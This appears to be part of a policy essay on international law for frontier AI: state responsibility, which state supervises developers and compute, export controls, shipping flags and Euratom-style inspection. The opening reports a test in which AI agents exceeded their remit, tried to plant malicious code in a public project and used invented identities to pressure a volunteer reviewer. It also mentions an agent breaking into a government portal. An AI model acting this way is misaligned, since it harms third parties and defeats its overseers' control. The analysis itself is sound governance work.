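The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, had its own incident a month later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. The institute had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters developers use to block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

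AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*), so Article 4 covers what its staff do. Nobody there told the model to attack the project, but that probably would not help the United Kingdom avoid responsibility. Article 7 attributes to a state even the acts of officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they act in an official capacity. No court has decided whether this rule applies to software. On a simpler view, the model was a tool, and running it on the open internet was the institute's act, just as driving a faulty van would have been. If Anthropic had run the same exercise in its own offices, the conduct would have been private, and a state could have been responsible only for failing to exercise due diligence.

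*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that AI systems that defend networks automatically disrupt the identifiable human intent on which sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend. This seems wrong, at least for due diligence. Albania's responsibility depended on its knowledge, not its intent, and when a government fails to regulate, the failure is that of human officials. For attribution, the Commission's articles contain no general requirement of intent, and whether intent matters depends on the rule the state has broken. On the use of force, International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) similarly gives objective facts more weight than a state's motives.

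A state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation, and the breach is missing here. In *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem asks whether a state can unintentionally violate another's sovereignty through an AI system. She starts from the two grounds in the Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations: infringing a state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions. A rejected change to a volunteer project does neither in any obvious way. If Mythos 5 had broken into the Medicare portal during the British test, Australia would have had a far stronger claim against Britain than it has against the United States.

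The institute's account of its own mistake closely fits the 2011 standard. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It now plans tighter network controls and real-time monitoring. In October AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. The more the institute learns about such behaviour, the more care the law would require in its next test.

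An international agency that tested models would run the same risk. International organisations can be responsible for their own wrongful acts, but their usual immunity would prevent the owner of a damaged system from suing them in national courts. A treaty would therefore have to settle in advance who pays when a test damages outside systems.

### Whether liability comes too late

Albania did not compensate Britain for its ships until the 1990s, more than 40 years after the judgment. The farmers near Trail had complained for about fifteen years before the arbitrators gave their final award. A remedy that slow would be almost worthless if an AI system did catastrophic damage.

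The International Court of Justice may never rule on the harm, because it can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1986, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. The United Kingdom accepts the Court's jurisdiction with exceptions. Victims could try national courts, but *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in liability there too, especially for the developers of models. Some victims will also choose not to sue, as Hugging Face has.

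The UN General Assembly can partly overcome the lack of jurisdiction by requesting an advisory opinion. It requested the climate opinion without needing the consent of the largest emitters, and a majority could ask the Court what states owe one another in controlling AI developers. The opinion would not be binding, but governments would find it harder to claim that they owed nothing.

Defenders of due diligence can also reply that it requires a state to pass laws, monitor companies and warn its neighbours before anything goes wrong, and that Uruguay's breach of its duty to notify did not depend on proof of pollution. This is only partly right, because under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The 2007 judgment applied that rule to genocide. A government with no AI safety law might therefore be careless for years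 without being in breach. A treaty could fix this by making each precaution a separate duty, so that a state without a reporting law would be in breach as soon as it missed the deadline for adopting one.

An agency could audit duties of that kind before a disaster happens or a court rules. It could check whether a country requires developers to contain agents during tests, monitor them as they run and report break-ins to the affected governments within days. It could then ask how many staff the regulator has to read the logs and whether the regulator has ever penalised anyone. Luo (2026) proposes that states carry out their duty partly through cloud companies, which can identify customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and cut off access. That would help against an unknown customer renting chips for an attack. It would have done little about the Medicare breach, because the developer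 was well known, the work looked routine and the useful evidence was in OpenAI's own logs.

Audits would also help clarify the legal standard. "Reasonable measures" is vague while governments have no agreed baseline, and a lenient government can say that nobody knows what good practice is. Courts look to outside standards when they exist. In *Pulp Mills*, the judges compared the mill with the European Union's published techniques for limiting pollution from paper-making, although neither country was in Europe. An AI agency's standards might serve the same purpose even if they were voluntary, and even against a state that had never joined, because general international law binds non-members too. The agency would still need that state's consent to check whether its regulator was applying the standards.

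## Deciding which state is responsible for a developer and its compute

Before an agency can audit how well a state supervises a developer, it has to know which state to audit. A frontier model can involve half a dozen states. The developer may be registered in one country and owned from another. Its compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run the model, may be in a third country and its engineers in a fourth. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, which the developer can copy to servers anywhere. The developer's customers may live in nearly every country.

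A treaty could hold the home state responsible, where the company is incorporated or controlled; the host state, where the data centre stands; or the market state, where people buy or use the model. It could also base responsibility on where the company's staff and the model's weights are located.

### Five tests

Incorporation is the easiest test to apply, because anyone can look up a company in a public register. The International Court of Justice relied on it in the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, when it held that Belgium could not sue Spain over the ruin of a company registered in Canada, even though most of the shareholders were Belgian. But the registering state may see little more than the accounts and the directors' names. It can fine the company or remove it from the register, but these penalties matter less if the staff and computers are abroad. A developer could escape that state's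 control by registering a subsidiary elsewhere and transferring the model to it, which might take a few days.

A test based on control of the parent company assigns responsibility according to who runs the corporate group, rather than where a company is registered. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has used this test for AI chips since November 2023. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader chip rule in 2025, it became less clear whether the requirement still covered subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) reports concerns that Chinese AI companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.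 On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement applies to these companies' subsidiaries wherever they are located, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

If responsibility falls on the state from which a developer is controlled, that state can demand records from the head office and order executives to stop a project in any country. This test works badly if nobody can tell who controls the developer. A developer could spread its shares among investors in several countries, hide an owner behind nominees, or move its headquarters.

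A host state can inspect the data centre, measure how much electricity it uses and find out who rents it, but usually can't tell what the tenant is computing. It can also cut the power, which no other government can do without its help. A developer that dislikes the host's rules can train its next model elsewhere or split the work among sites in several countries. For now, making the host state responsible would often mean making the United States responsible. Dutch members of parliament put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 80 per cent and Europe's at about 5. Aerdts, the state secretary for economic affairs, traced those figures to a June 2025 article by the research group Epoch AI and had no newer ones (*Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, 2026).

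Tracking the staff and the weights is harder. A government can question engineers on its territory and seize a server, but it may not know the server holds a frontier model, and it can never be sure it has seized the only copy. Engineers can also work remotely. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export-control category for the weights of some advanced models. The government never enforced the category and formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

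A market state can see how a model affects its users there, and it can require more information from the developer as a condition of sale. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to document their training methods and data, as Aerdts told parliament. A market state can also fine the developer or ban the product, but only within its own territory. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks and kept the service running everywhere else. A developer can leave a small market at little cost. If it uses a model only internally, as OpenAI did with the agent that broke into the Australian portal, there may be no market state.

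### The June 2026 shutdown

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, Fortune reported. It did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). But Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to check its customers' nationalities.

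Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain hacking-related tasks. It called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way.

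Dutch members of parliament asked their government whether European users had lost access to a frontier model purely because of a domestic American decision, with no European say or right of appeal. State secretary Aerdts replied on 31 August that they had, that the Dutch government had received no warning, and that no European model was comparable. The United States had lifted the restrictions by then. Aerdts expected little harm to Dutch business because enough other good models were available, but would not assume that a future order would do as little harm.

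The United States had effective control over Anthropic's models, and the Netherlands, as a market state, had none. It is less clear which connection gave the United States that control, because Anthropic is incorporated and headquartered there and employs most of its staff there, so several tests identify the same government. If the weights and engineers had been at a foreign subsidiary, an order to its American parent might have taken much longer to work. The order to Anthropic is also much better evidence that a home state can shut off a model than that it can understand the model's risks, since officials could act without publicly showing that they understood them.

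The legal basis was uncertain too. BIS had long held that a company was not exporting software if foreigners could use it on an American server but not download it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. An order to stop foreigners from chatting with a model is hard to reconcile with that view. Anthropic complied within hours anyway, so a home state may not need a strong legal argument to stop a company that depends on its goodwill.

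### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS had also held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese developer that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country. BIS put a rule into force on 19 November 2026 to prevent this.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator must apply for a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get one. BIS exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

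The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that BIS uses to rate chips. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS adds up the chips in data centres that share work over a network as if they were one site, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold just by dividing a cluster among several buildings.

If a Malaysian firm rents machines in Malaysia to a Chinese developer, none of the five tests makes the United States responsible, but BIS claims authority because the chips contain American technology. The origin of the chips is in effect another test. It could be very useful to an AI agency because few companies can design chips good enough for frontier training. A developer could avoid this test by using Chinese chips, if it could get enough good ones.

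There is little evidence that the rule works, because it has been in force for only about two weeks. BIS relies on data centres and chip sellers to find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, and a customer could hide its owner behind a shell company. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, which suggests that it relies on host states to help police foreign data centres. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it thinks buyers are especially likely to divert them. American-headquartered companies are exempt if the suppliers file reports, so even here control of the parent company can matter more than location.

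### What cloud providers must ask and report

A cloud provider is an obvious source of information for a regulator because it knows who is paying to rent its computing power and roughly how much they use. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed "know your customer" rules, similar to those for banks, that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. The providers would also have to report any transaction that could let a foreigner train a large AI model with potential uses in malicious hacking, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*.

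The department does not appear to have finalised the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as not enacted in March 2025, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The reporting duty came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. But the identity checks came from an order Trump issued at the end of his first term, so his administration might find them easier to revive.

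Congress has tried to give BIS direct authority over rented compute. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). Under the bill, BIS could license foreigners' remote use of controlled chips and penalise violations. The November rule does less, because BIS must still act through the supply of the chips. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026) and does not appear to have become law. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

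The duties that BIS has adopted are conditions for getting chips. In 2024 it offered foreign data centres a faster route to American chips if they passed a review. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give details about their customers, and that the host government would have to assure the United States that the technology would be secure. Since 15 January 2026, companies that want case-by-case review of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 have had to certify customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The ownership checks in the November rule are the broadest duty so far.

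Almost all these duties concern who the customer is rather than what the customer is training. An American developer could train an extremely dangerous model in a rented data centre and pass every check. The 2024 proposal came closer to what an AI agency would need, but it covered only foreign customers. An agency would want providers to report every large training run to both the host state and the home state, whatever the customer's nationality.

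### One model, several governments

Suppose a Californian developer registers a subsidiary in Singapore to own its next model. It trains the model in a data centre in Bahrain that belongs to a local firm, stores the weights in the Netherlands and sells access worldwide. Most of its engineers stay in California.

Singapore is responsible under the incorporation test. It can demand the subsidiary's accounts and fine it, but it cannot physically stop a training run in Bahrain. The United States is responsible under the control test, and it can order the parent to stop the run, delete the weights or cut off users. It could also refuse to license the chip exports in advance. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists Bahrain in the country groups for which the November rule restored licence requirements.

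Bahrain can count the chips and turn off the power. The local firm can identify its tenant, but it probably cannot test a model it has no right to open, so requiring it to do so would be pointless. If responsibility follows the staff and the weights, it is split between the United States and the Netherlands, and Dutch police could seize the servers while a copy of the weights remained in Bahrain. Under the place-of-use test, every country where the developer sells access has a claim.

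Once the model is on sale, the duties overlap. The developer might have to write separate safety reports for the European Commission, California and any other government that asked. It could also receive conflicting orders. If the Commission demanded access to evaluate the model while the United States barred foreigners from using the model, as it did in June, the developer would have to disobey one of them.

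The engineers might use the model internally for months between the end of training and the sale. The AI Act may not apply yet, even though the weights are on a Dutch server. California does not require an independent test, and apparently the federal government does not either. Singapore and Bahrain could argue that the developer is really American. So possibly none of the four governments with some authority over the model would have a duty to get it tested.

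### Primary and secondary responsibility

A treaty could deal with both the overlap and the gap by assigning each duty to one state and naming a second that must act if the first does not. For most duties, the first state should probably be the one that controls the parent, because it can give orders about the subsidiary, the staff and the weights at the same time. In the example, the duties might be divided as follows.

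| Duty | Primary state | Secondary state |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model tested before internal use or sale | United States | Singapore |
| Declare the chips and identify the tenant | Bahrain | United States, through chip licences |
| Stop a dangerous training run | United States | Bahrain, by cutting the power |
| Protect the weights | United States | Netherlands, for servers on its territory |
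| Make the developer report serious incidents | United States | The state where the harm occurs |

Market states would accept the primary state's test unless the agency found it inadequate, but each could still keep a dangerous model off its own market. Seabed law goes further. If a mining company has the nationality of one state but is controlled by another state or its nationals, both states must sponsor it. With AI, two equal supervisors might each wait for the other to act, so the treaty would need to specify when the secondary state must step in. This might be when the primary state had not approved a test within 60 days, or immediately if the agency found an urgent danger. Every state would still owe due diligence under general international law.

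The EU's data protection law divides responsibility in a similar way. The regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment takes the lead. Regulators in other countries can object, and in urgent cases they can impose their own measures for up to three months. OpenAI had no such establishment when Italy acted in 2023, so Italy did not have to defer to another country's regulator. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users, and Ireland's regulator became the lead. An AI treaty that used the same test would let a developer choose its supervisor by choosing where to open an office, which is easier than changing who controls the parent company.

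If the United States did not join the treaty, no state in the example would have primary responsibility for testing. The duty would pass to Singapore, which could fine the subsidiary, and Bahrain could refuse to power the run until someone had approved a test plan. But Bahrain needs American licences for its chips, and it might not want to annoy Washington over a model that an American company was paying to train there. Dividing responsibility into primary and secondary would work best among governments that want developers checked and disagree only about who should do it.

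## Companies that move to lenient states, and what shipping shows

If a treaty makes one state responsible for a developer, the developer may try to move to a more lenient state. Shipowners have done this for about a century by registering their ships in countries with low taxes and light rules. These registries are called open registries or flags of convenience. Governments responded by inspecting foreign ships that enter their ports, and the results are evidence of what a state can do about a company whose own government supervises it badly.

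### How a ship gets its nationality

On the high seas, normally only the flag state, where the owner has registered the ship, has authority over it. Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) lets every state set its own conditions for registration but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Under Article 94, the flag state must effectively control its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. It must keep a register, apply its law to the master and crew, have ships surveyed before it registers them, and take measures to keep them safe at sea.

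The convention does not define a "genuine link". Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, traces how the phrase weakened. Under a 1956 draft, other states' duty to recognise a ship's nationality depended on the link, but a UN conference dropped that wording two years later. In 1999 Guinea argued before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that it need not recognise the tanker Saiga as a ship of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because that state had no authority over the ship's owner. The Tribunal rejected this, holding that the link exists to help flag states carry out their duties, not to give other states grounds for challenging a registration. A state that suspects neglect can only report it to the flag state. An AI treaty that relied on incorporation, without defining a real connection to the company, might leave other states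 with equally little power to challenge where a company is registered.

On 1 January 2026, ships registered in Liberia could carry 447 million deadweight tons, those in Panama 350 million and those in the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). These three registries held about 45 per cent of the world's capacity of 2.5 billion tons, or 58 per cent with Singapore and Hong Kong included. The biggest owners were in Greece, China and Japan. Estimates of the total share held by open registries depend on which ones are counted. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only the ten largest, while Cavalcanti de Mello Filho gives more than 70 per cent.

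Low taxes and light regulation made these registries popular after the Second World War. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) attributes their recent growth more to round-the-clock service, predictable prices and good inspection records. The inspection records support this account, though a trade magazine might be expected to flatter the industry. Liberia and the Marshall Islands are small and poor, but they have respectable registries. They rely on a few offices in shipping centres, on classification societies (private bodies that survey ships) and on the power to strike a bad ship off the register. A small state such as Singapore might likewise supervise a large AI developer competently if it wanted to.

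### What happens in port

A port state can board a foreign ship because the ship has entered its territory. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, the maritime authorities of 26 European countries and Canada inspect ships to common rules and share the results. Russia was also a member until the others suspended it in 2022. The memorandum is an administrative agreement, not a treaty. Its members apply the main safety conventions even to ships whose flag states have not ratified them, so an owner gains no advantage in these ports by registering a ship in a state that has not ratified a convention.

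A notice from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, *The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2025* (2025), explains how a ship's risk profile determines the time between inspections. A database recalculates every ship's profile daily from the ship's type, age, flag and classification society, the record of the company that runs it, and any deficiencies and detentions in the past 36 months. A high-risk ship is due for inspection six months after its last one, a standard-risk ship after 12 months and a low-risk ship after 36.

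The inspector boards, reads the certificates, checks that the crew has fixed earlier faults, and looks over the ship from the bridge to the engine room. If there is evidence that the ship falls well short of the standards, the inspector examines it in more detail. High-risk ships, and tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old, get an expanded inspection and must stay in port until it is finished. The inspector gives the master a report of the deficiencies. If any are clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the inspector informs the flag state and detains the ship until the danger is gone. The owner pays for an inspection that ends in detention, but can appeal.

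A ship that is detained repeatedly is banned from every port in the region. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least 12. The third lasts at least 24 months and becomes permanent if the owner cannot meet strict conditions by then, including moving the ship to a well-rated flag. Any detention after the third ban leads to a permanent ban. Selling or reflagging the ship does not lift a ban.

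In 2025 inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections, found deficiencies in 9,879 of them, detained ships 688 times and banned 19, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). The organisation also ranks flags by their detentions over three years, with 40 on the latest white list, 19 on the grey and 10 on the black.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
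|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

A flag with a poor record raises a ship's risk profile, so owners of sound ships have a reason to avoid it, and registries that want good customers have a reason to remove bad ships. Panama found that bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers over 15 years old accounted for more than 70 per cent of its detentions between 2023 and mid-2025. It set age limits and removed shadow-fleet tankers, which carry sanctioned oil, and its fleet shrank by 1.9 per cent. Panama was still on the Paris grey list when Lloyd's List reported this. It has since reached the white list, though the clean-up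 may not be the only reason.

### Whether inspections make ships safer

Inspections seem to get ships repaired. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied 874 repeat inspections in Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and found that reported deficiencies fell by 63 per cent at the next inspection. Some owners may have fixed only what they expected inspectors to look at, so accidents are a better test. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, combined 183,819 inspections with six years of accident records. They could measure an effect on the probability of very serious accidents, but not on the probability of less serious ones.

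The evidence for the current risk-based system, which began in January 2011, is weaker. Yang, Yang and Teixeira, in *Comparative Analysis of the Impact of New Inspection Regime*, credit it with a lower and more stable detention rate. But by their figures, the rate fell from about 5.5 per cent in 2007 to 3.3 per cent in 2010, before the system started, and then rose to 3.6 per cent in 2011. By 2025 it was 4.18 per cent. This rise is hard to interpret, because detentions increase both when ships get worse and when inspectors get better at picking out bad ships.

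Christiaan Heij, an econometrician in Rotterdam, questions the assumption that ships with a high risk of detention are also the most likely to have accidents. A study reported by TradeWinds found that more than 70 per cent of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had an inspection that year. This may be partly because low-risk ships can go three years between inspections, but the researchers think better prediction could nearly halve the number of risky ships missed. An AI agency might make the same mistake by concentrating on developers with untidy paperwork rather than those with the most dangerous models.

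Some owners respond by moving again. *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?*, a study of 7,500 ships, found that vessels in poor condition were more likely to change flag or classification society. Yang and colleagues note that some banned ships went to work in other regions.

### Tankers that avoid the ports

Port inspections can't catch ships that never call at the port. The Paris organisation admits that substandard ships escape its system by passing through its members' coastal waters without stopping. Many of these ships belong to the shadow fleet. Cook (2026) reports in *EU Sends Warning To Russia As It Boards 'Shadow Fleet' Tanker* that the British government estimated the Russian part of this fleet at more than 700 vessels, carrying three quarters of Russia's sanctioned oil.

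Some of these ships have a valid registration from a state that knowingly shelters them. Lloyd's List calls such states "flags of deceit". Other ships claim a registration they never received. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, counted 529 falsely flagged ships between April 2025 and April 2026, and nearly 40 states had their flags misused, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026).

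FleetLeaks' *EU Stops Sixth Shadow Fleet Tanker Suspected of False Flag* (2026) reports that the tanker Sun sailed under false flags of Timor-Leste and Benin in 2025 and was claiming Cameroon's flag when Italian forces boarded it in August 2026. On 13 November an EU mission boarded the Midag, which tracking sites listed under the flag of landlocked Zimbabwe, confirmed that the flag was false, and let the ship sail on (The Insider's *EU forces board Russian "shadow fleet" tanker*, 2026). In December Spanish sailors in the Arabian Sea found that the Soufia 1 had no nationality, and the EU released that ship too (gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding*, 2026).

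Cavalcanti de Mello Filho writes that any state may enforce its laws against a stateless ship. If so, the EU had more legal room than it used. Holding an old tanker means finding a port for it, paying for its upkeep and perhaps quarrelling with Russia, so governments may reasonably prefer to take photographs and leave. For validly registered ships, he proposes that other states could refuse to recognise the flag state's exclusive authority if that state was plainly unwilling to control them. He accepts that unwillingness would be hard to prove. Governments have chosen something much milder. IMO's voluntary *Guidelines on the registration of ships* (2026) advise registries to verify owners and demand proof that the previous registry has deleted the ship.

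### Markets and chips as ports

For AI, the nearest equivalents of a port are markets and chip exports, since a state can restrict either without the home state's permission.

But a detained ship costs its owner money every day and cannot work anywhere else. A regulator that blocks an AI service has no comparable asset in its hands, and the developer can keep running the model in other countries. Some developers would rather lose the market. In 2024 Meta withheld its new models that could process images from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

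Blocking a service also doesn't stop people from using a model whose weights they can download. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone in Italy with suitable hardware could still download and run them. Market controls also don't cover models that a developer uses only internally, which may be its most capable.

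The rankings would not transfer well to AI either. The Paris organisation does not rank a flag until its ships have had at least 30 inspections in three years. There are so few frontier developers that a ranking of their home states would mostly reflect chance.

Shipping bans that remain in force when a ship changes flag are a better example for an AI agency to follow. Authorities can keep enforcing them because every ship has one IMO number for life. A developer can copy, retrain and rename an AI model, so the agency would do better to attach its records to the people and companies in control, and perhaps to the chips.

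### How likely developers are to move

Reflagging a ship is mostly paperwork and doesn't require changing the ship or its trade. A developer can change its registered address almost as easily. But a data centre, unlike a ship on the high seas, is always in some state's territory, so a developer that wants to escape regulation has to move its people and computers as well as its registration.

Most small countries could not power a relocating AI company's largest data centres, since a one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. The United Arab Emirates is one of the few that could. In May 2025 it announced a five-gigawatt campus with American partners, including OpenAI for the first gigawatt. But the campus depends on American chips, which need American export licences, so moving there would do little to free a company from US control.

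Staff are easier to move. In 2025 the start-up Manus moved its headquarters and core engineers from China to Singapore. It seems to have wanted foreign capital and customers more than weaker safety rules. It built its product on other companies' models, so it had no large training cluster to leave behind. The move did not fully free it from Chinese oversight. After Meta agreed to buy it, China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls.

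A frontier developer is therefore unlikely to move its whole operation to a small, lenient state in the next few years. Moving a single training run is much more plausible, and Chinese developers have already rented compute abroad to get around American chip controls. As training methods improve, training a dangerous model will take fewer chips, so more countries will be able to host the training.

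A company's threat to leave can work even when the company is unlikely to go. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a California AI safety bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill a month later, though he gave other reasons. California has since adopted a milder law, and OpenAI is still in San Francisco.

### Whether direct regulation would stop it

One argument for direct regulation is that a company could not escape an agency's rules by moving to another country. This is largely true among the agency's members, because if the agency itself licensed developers, moving from a strict member to a lenient one would change nothing. Shipping would benefit greatly from such a system, since its problem is mostly with lenient states that already belong to the IMO, such as Cameroon, Tanzania and the Comoros. The IMO writes safety rules but cannot detain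 a ship or cancel a registration.

The main problem for an AI agency is more likely to be states that never join, because it would have no authority over a developer based entirely in one of them. Member states could still apply the agency's standards to that developer's products at their own borders, as the Paris authorities do with ships from states outside a convention, but this would not require the agency to regulate companies directly.

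Whether the United States joins matters more here than whether the agency regulates companies directly. If it joined, its control over chips and parent companies would block most of the ways American developers could avoid the rules by moving abroad, even if the treaty bound only states. If it stayed out, those developers could avoid the rules without moving.

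## International bodies that bind companies directly

A few international bodies already regulate companies directly. The European Commission has supervised nuclear operators for more than 60 years, and in August 2026 it gained the power to punish AI developers. The International Seabed Authority, an organisation of states, regulates mining companies through contracts. Governments had to give something up in each case, and what they gave up largely explains how well each body can deal with a company that disobeys.

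### Nuclear operators and Euratom

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957, when energy was short. The United States, then the largest supplier of nuclear material, would export it only for civilian uses that it could trace. Common supervision also looked like a way to keep West Germany from building nuclear weapons. The six governments therefore made what is now the European Commission responsible for checking their civilian nuclear industry. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that these checks no longer fall within national sovereignty.

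The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) places duties directly on operators. Anyone who runs a plant that produces or uses nuclear material must declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission, keep records of the material and show them to the Commission. Companies that reprocess used fuel also need the Commission to approve their chemical techniques, a power the IAEA does not have over operators. The operator deals with the Commission directly and only has to tell its own government what it has sent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the company reports to its government, which reports to the inspectorate.

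The Commission recruits its own inspectors. It must consult a government before an inspector's first assignment in the country, but this covers all later visits. Inspectors may at any time enter any place, see any data and question anyone who works with the material, as far as their task requires. National officials may accompany them but may not delay them. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. National authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get access. Most visits are planned, but 82 inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021 were unannounced or at short notice.

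Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty lists four penalties for companies: a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside administrators, and the removal of nuclear material. Euratom formally owns the fissile material in the EU, so removing it ends a company's right to use the material but doesn't confiscate the company's property.

The Commission has put a company under administration once. In May 1990 workers at Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a factory with about 200 employees at Lingen in West Germany, left a pallet carrying about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium oxide beside some empty containers. Another employee assumed the pallet's containers were empty too, replaced their radioactivity labels and sent them off. They went by lorry to Luxembourg and then by air to Seattle. The company learned of its mistake only when its American parent checked the containers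 for radiation, and told the Commission the next day.

In *Commission Decision 90/413/Euratom* (1990), the European Commission attributed a company's breaches to negligence, not intent, but considered them too serious for a warning and placed the company under administration. The administrators, who began work on 21 August, could see every document and office and give any instruction to managers or staff, but only on matters connected with nuclear safeguards. The company sued in October and pointed out that it had already tightened its procedures, partly on the orders of the state government of Lower Saxony.

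A lawsuit of this kind normally suspends the penalty, so the Commission asked for immediate enforcement. The Court of Justice granted the request in *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* on 7 December 1990, two weeks before the four months ran out. By then the company had agreed to remain under administration for the full term. In 1993 the Court confirmed that the Commission may act against past breaches as well as continuing ones.

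This was remarkably quick for an international body. Outsiders were giving orders inside a private factory just over three months after an accident that had harmed nobody. An AI agency with the same power could send administrators into a developer whose agents kept escaping from tests, and limit the administrators' role to containment and monitoring. Like the operator of the Lingen factory, a developer may not know that anything has got out until someone else notices.

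But Lingen was an easy case, because the company admitted the facts and the German government agreed to the administrators. The treaty requires that agreement, so a government that wanted to protect its company could have blocked the appointment. Mildenstein lists seven other cases in which the Commission imposed a penalty, the latest in 2006, and all seven ended in warnings. Nobody knows how well Article 83 would work against a company that resisted with its government's support.

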